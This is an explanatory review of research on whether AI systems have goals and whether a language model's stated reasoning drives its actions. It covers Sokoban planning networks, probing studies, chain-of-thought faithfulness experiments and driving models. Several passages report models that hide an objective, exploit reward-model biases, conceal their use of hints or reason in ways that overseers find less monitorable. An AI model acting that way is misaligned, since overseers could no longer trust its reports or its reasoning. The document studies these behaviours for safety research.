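In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found plans they could read without a probe. Some channels stand for directions. If the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there.

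The network builds a route from both ends. Its weights activate squares next to the boxes and the targets, then extend each piece of route a few squares at a time until the pieces meet. If a piece runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and erases it. When two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. The weights that extend the routes encode where a push would move a box, so training produced part of a world-model that nobody designed.

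Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

They also compared editing the channels directly with editing along a probe's direction, and counted how often each method made the network choose a different move.

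| What was edited | Channels | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned player movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan, like activation b in the heater network. Their conclusion fits the results for the player but seems too strong for the boxes, since the probe did nearly as well there, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already found the decoded plan to be causal.

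The network's preference for short routes is harder to locate. Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value that was lower for longer routes, even though each step reduced the reward by 0.1 during training. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and it can then suppress the competing routes. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. The preference affects behaviour, but it results from how the planner works rather than from a quantity that the planner reads.

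Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced this term for a trained system that runs a search guided by an objective, which may differ from the one used in training. They identify the planning process as the search and the activations in the plan channels as a learned value function. If they are right, a system can search for ways to reach a goal without storing all its preferences in one place. For instance, someone who wanted this network to leave the boxes where they were would have to change the weights that start routes at the targets.

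### A language model's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a small grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, reasoning in writing before each move.

To decode what the model represented about the map, Arghal and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of a square, and the probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The decoded maps often marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, and showed walls poorly. When the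 researchers kept only the square most likely to be the goal, it was on average less than two steps from the true goal.

Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves fitted the decoded map. Averaged over five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true one. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true map, 58% on average were optimal on the decoded one. They infer that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

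That is a reasonable way to distinguish a bad map from a missing goal, but some matches may be due to chance. In an open space, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily count as optimal on a wrong map. Conversely, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true map, depending on grid size. The model has access to the text of the map while it reasons, so it need not rely on the information the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

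A probe could also decode the model's plans. It predicted the next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% by guessing. Accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% to 60% over the same period. Reasoning may turn information about the grid into information about the next move.

Arghal and colleagues intervened on the model, but not on the decoded map or plan. They ran it on two versions of a grid, with the agent or the goal in different places, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, provided they chose the right positions in the text. The copied activations together therefore contain enough to determine the move. But copying every layer carries over nearly everything the model has computed at those positions,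 so the result does not show that the model uses the particular map that the probe found. A direct test would change only the goal's position on the decoded map and check whether the model moved toward the new square.

### Retargeting the search

If an AI system kept its goal in one place, we might be able to replace that goal. Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the part of the system that searches for plans and the system's own concept of something we want, such as what its user intends. They would then aim the search at that concept. In the heater agent, this would mean replacing U and leaving the world-model and the planner unchanged.

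The proposal requires that the system has learned a suitable concept, which raises the questions about shared concepts discussed earlier. It also requires a general-purpose search whose target is stored separately from it, and which would work equally well with a different target. The target would then be much like Benson-Tilsen's telopheme, a small element that an outsider could rewrite to redirect the whole system.

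The robot planner in *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) searches for actions whose predicted result is close to a target, and anyone can change the target without retraining the world-model. But a planner that can be given any goal may still be bad at achieving most of them. On every task, the robot planner succeeded more often with two rounds of search towards an intermediate target than with thirty rounds towards the final goal.

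Critics doubt that training will produce a general search. A practical system can consider only a few plans, so its skill depends mostly on which ones it considers. A chess program, for example, relies on rules for judging positions and tables of solved endgames, all designed for winning. If we asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, its search would still run, but the tables would be useless and the rules would steer it toward the wrong moves. Since training rewards efficiency, it may build shortcuts for one goal into every part of the system.

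Wentworth expects a capable system to rely on shortcuts that work for many goals, or to generate new ones as part of the search. In route-finding, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide to which roads to try first, and a program can calculate it for any destination. Whether trained systems mostly learn shortcuts like this or ones more like the endgame tables is an empirical question.

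The proposal also depends heavily on the quality of the tools. If researchers can identify only a few of a system's representations, they may still notice a suspicious one, but they can't safely rewrite a goal they have only partly found. The maze network, for example, kept responding to cheese through parts that nobody had identified.

### Goal slots and local habits

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the common picture behind retargeting, in which an AI system has a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine" that contains its world-model and its ability to reason about means. Changing the goal in the slot would smoothly redirect the engine. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In the messy kind, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and it is hard to tell which parts are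 goals and which are beliefs or skills.

He thinks this is a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. We can reason through a task we have never seen before, which suggests that we have some kind of engine. But someone who didn't want a biscuit may take one when they walk past the tin, without deciding to. A bond trader's instincts may beat careful calculation in the bond market but fail in a different market.

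The maze network is closer to the messy end. It can head for at least two destinations, and its choice depends partly on how near the cheese is. But it is weak evidence about more capable systems, because its training involved only one kind of goal and did not favour learning a search that could serve other goals. Carlsmith argues that systems gain more from explicit reasoning about means when they must handle many different tasks, and more from habits when they must act quickly in familiar conditions.

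GPT-OSS-20B takes its goal from the prompt, so it has something like a slot. It showed both tendencies in further tests by Arghal and colleagues. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Rewriting the goal in the prompt would not remove that association.

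If an AI system's values and skills were intertwined, that would also affect how well it performed after being retargeted. Carlsmith imagines two people with similar abilities who take jobs on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to an animal charity, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob has good reason to do the job well, but he is distracted by horror and handles the animals too gently, so Fred is probably the better worker. If an AI system's values shaped what it notices and how it carries out a task, researchers who replaced its goal would also have to retrain many of those habits.

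## Whether a language model's stated objective drives its actions

People can usually change a language model's goal by changing its prompt. The model often also states its goal, either before it acts or when asked. These statements are much easier to read than a network's activations, but the goal they describe may not be the one that drives the model's actions.

### Four things called the objective

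Suppose we put a language model in charge of the heater and tell it to keep the room warm. It writes that the room is cold and that it should switch the heater on, then does so. If we ask what it was doing, it answers that it was keeping the room warm. The prompt, the reasoning and the report all state the same objective. But the model may have learned in training that users give good ratings when they see the heater running. The goal driving its actions might then be to get a good rating, and on a cold day nothing it wrote or did would reveal this.

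Each of the four needs its own test.

| Objective | Where we find it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The instructions | Ask for a cool room instead, and see whether the model turns the heater off |
| In the written reasoning | What the model writes before acting | Edit the reasoning, leave the prompt alone, and see whether the action changes |
| Reported | Its explanation of what it did | Add something that changes its action, and see whether the explanation mentions it |
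| Operative | Whatever drives its actions | Arrange things so that two possible goals favour different actions |

To test which goal drives the model's actions, we could tell it that today's user likes to see the heater off, however cold it is. A model whose goal was a warm room would keep heating, while one whose goal was a good rating would stop.

A model can pass some of these tests even when its stated objective doesn't drive its actions. It might follow every change to the prompt because obedience gets good ratings. An edit to its reasoning might change its action because the model treats the new text as an instruction, even if the reasoning it writes normally has little effect on what it does.

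### Working out one action and taking another

A model's written reasoning can be correct and still have little effect on what it does next. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simple game. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own average. An untried button might give more than the best one found so far. A standard rule called UCB ("upper confidence bound") accounts for this by adding a bonus to each button's average so far, with a larger bonus for buttons the player has rarely pressed. The rule usually ranks an untried button highest.

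The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2024, to write out this rule, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. Over 64 games, the model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even when its calculation was correct, it often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. It did this 58% of the time and pressed the button the rule recommended only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%.)

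The model had the information it needed, like the people in Duncan's experiments who could explain the plus and minus signs but did not act on them. It failed at selection, because the values it calculated mostly did not determine its choice. Rewards still influenced the model. In another experiment, the researchers made it try every button at the start, and it then did almost as well as the UCB rule, because its tendency to avoid untried buttons could no longer affect its results.

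Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on the rewards they earned after reasoning. Both versions played better, and the 2B version tried more of the buttons, though still too few. They did not train the 27B version, in which they had measured the gap, and they tested no frontier models. Their results show that a model can work out the right action and not take it, but they don't show how often the most capable models of 2026 do this.

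### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

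Other researchers have found higher rates for the same DeepSeek model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) reported that the model described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (March 2026) reported an average of 67% across five kinds of hint, with rates for each kind ranging from 31% to 88%. So the figure depends heavily on the hints, the questions and how the researchers judge the answers.

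Newer models also vary in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, the average ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96% of the hints about how its answer would be graded, but only 24% of those that invited it to flatter someone by agreeing.

Models can also give reasons that misstate what determined their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild is not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time.

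Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. Someone explaining why she chose a restaurant might mention the food and forget to say that a friend recommended the place. In their December 2025 experiments with Llama 3 and Gemma 3, much of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other tests, including over half of it in some models. Letting the models write more also made them much more likely to mention the hint.

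A model can give a false explanation of its answer without concealing an objective. A model that follows an expert's opinion, for example, may have only the objective of answering correctly and use the opinion as evidence. Following a leaked grading program to an answer that the model could identify as wrong would be stronger evidence of a concealed objective, because the correct answer would then differ from the high-scoring one.

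### Editing a driving model's reasons

A more direct test is to change the reasoning itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this by inserting mistakes and paraphrases, and found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Driving models suit this kind of experiment because many describe the scene, state a decision and then output a path for the car. We can then measure in metres how far an edit to the reasoning moves the path.

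Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL on about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning. When the model planned, they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene. Its score for matching a human driver over the next three seconds fell from 92.6 to 92.4 out of 100. A version trained without any reasoning or camera images scored 92.9. The score depended on a text description of the car's speed, recent movements and route, and a version trained without that information scored 54.6.

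The researchers also mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in this description, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for going one way and then planned to go the other, following the altered history. The recorded movement evidently influenced the plan much more than the reasoning did. Training could produce this because a car's speed and direction are usually a good guide to where it will be three seconds later.

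A score can stay the same on average while individual plans change, so comparing the paths themselves is a better test. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this in October 2026 with four driving models. Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they also paraphrased the original reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

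effect = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrased path, original path)

For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The distances below are averages along the path, in metres.

| Model and test scenes | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
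| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of reasoning mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to content, but rewriting the decision in its reasoning moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

When AutoVLA's unedited reasoning mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. So AutoVLA's reasoning predicted its path well, even though rewriting that reasoning had little effect. Rewriting had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5, although its reasoning did not predict which way it would go.

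AutoVLA resembles the heater with a lamp labelled "goal: warm room", which lit up whenever the heater ran but didn't control it. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the stated direction and the path. The Alpamayo result is harder to interpret because the model's reasoning often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left may still end up further right if the road bends that way. The table also shows only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new reasoning described, as it should if the model were acting on that reasoning.

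*CausalDriveBench* (September 2026) reached a stronger conclusion, that current driving models produce their reasoning in parallel with the path and do not derive the path from it. When models were given reasons for braking hard, turning or accelerating in the same scene, their paths were nearly identical as long as they had either camera images or a record of the car's movement. Manalu and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too general, because Alpamayo-1.5 consistently responded to changes in content. It differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in its further reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the connection between reasoning and path. But reinforcement learning did not restore that connection in Song and colleagues' models, and a single pair of models is weak evidence.

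### When a task needs written reasoning

Models in these experiments could often do the task without reasoning in writing. They could recognise a simple hint at once and extend a car's path from its recent movement. If a task is too hard for that, the model has to work out the answer in writing, so the text is more likely to show what the model is doing.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) tested this idea. METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's hint experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, using mathematics problems that the models could not solve and 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, the researchers asked the models to interpret each clue without it.

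In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which a model might have both hidden its main steps and failed to mention the clue. A second model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the runs without one. Dhoot repeated a related study on 11 models from six families and likewise found that models conceal their use of hints mostly when the hints are simple.

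METR's result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this reasoning as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though the model misstates where the numbers came from. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed to do so, even when the clue was difficult. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

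A model may need to write out its reasoning to work through a complicated plan, but a goal such as "get a good rating" is short enough to influence the model without being written down. METR's evidence therefore supports reading a model's reasoning to find out what it is planning, more than to find out why. The evidence is also from 2025, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

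### A model trained to hide its objective

A method for finding hidden objectives is hard to judge without a model whose hidden objective we already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network whose scores for replies are meant to predict how much people will like them. Marks and colleagues gave their model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, including by exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

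The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to avoid revealing its objective when asked. Afterwards, the model also exploited the other five, which had appeared only in the documents.

The model also exploited a bias that nobody had trained it to exploit. This is much better evidence of an operative goal than the 47 trained behaviours alone, which could have been separate habits. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not lead the model to exploit a different bias. The new behaviour makes sense if the model combined a belief about what reward models score highly with a tendency to do whatever they score highly. Heyes and Dickinson's tests for belief and desire are meant to detect this kind of combination in animals.

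The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams found the objective. They searched the training data, looked for relevant features in the model's activations, and tried prompts designed to make it reveal the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

The experiment was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents about the biases the model was exploiting. If a model had picked up an objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents. Still, the audit shows that investigators can sometimes discover a goal that directs a model's behaviour even when it appears in neither the model's statements nor the prompt.

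### Could any test settle which goal a system has?

Rajcic and Søgaard would question the three teams' findings. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any attempt to do so measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is one of the measures they criticise.

One of their arguments is that we can always describe a goal more finely by adding another condition. A mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that would relieve its hunger. It might want the cheese now or only want to claim it for later. Many such descriptions will fit what the mouse has done so far.

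Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal. Different mechanisms can make a mouse pursue cheese, so there may be no common internal sign of that goal. A mouse might also search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. In that case, Rajcic and Søgaard say, part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse.

They support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. They trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither did better than guessing. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But these networks only sorted data points into groups, so they had no outcomes to pursue. The failure also shows only that these two kinds of classifier could not find a pattern across many networks. Bush and colleagues instead studied the activations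 of a single network that plays Sokoban and changed its route by editing them, which would have been very unlikely if those activations were unrelated to its plans.

Interventions can also answer many of the questions about the mouse. We could offer it white cheese and yellow plastic, or feed it until it was full and see whether it still ran. Each experiment would distinguish between two descriptions that fitted the earlier behaviour equally well. The five untrained biases distinguished between two descriptions of Marks and colleagues' model, because "add chocolate to recipes" and "do what reward models like" predicted different behaviour. Song and colleagues' mirrored history showed that "continue the recorded movement" described their driving model's planning better than "do what the reasoning recommends".

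Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this process has no natural end, since a finite number of experiments always leaves some descriptions untested. But the same is true of any scientific hypothesis, and we can still find out that one description is better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Arghal and colleagues responded to the critique by combining tests of behaviour with a study of the model's internal representations.

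They propose observing how systems behave in realistic simulations with several agents, instead of looking for goals inside the systems. This would reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but it would not avoid the problem. As they acknowledge, people may in future use AI systems in ways that today's simulations do not cover. To predict what a system will do in those conditions, we need some idea of which features of its past behaviour will continue, and attributing a goal to it is one way to specify them.

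How precisely we need to identify the goal depends on the decision we have to make. Marks and colleagues' model might be trying to please all reward models, or only those with the biases it had read about. The researchers did not have to settle this question to show that the model had an objective its users would not want. But someone who planned to correct the model by training it with a new reward model would need to answer it.
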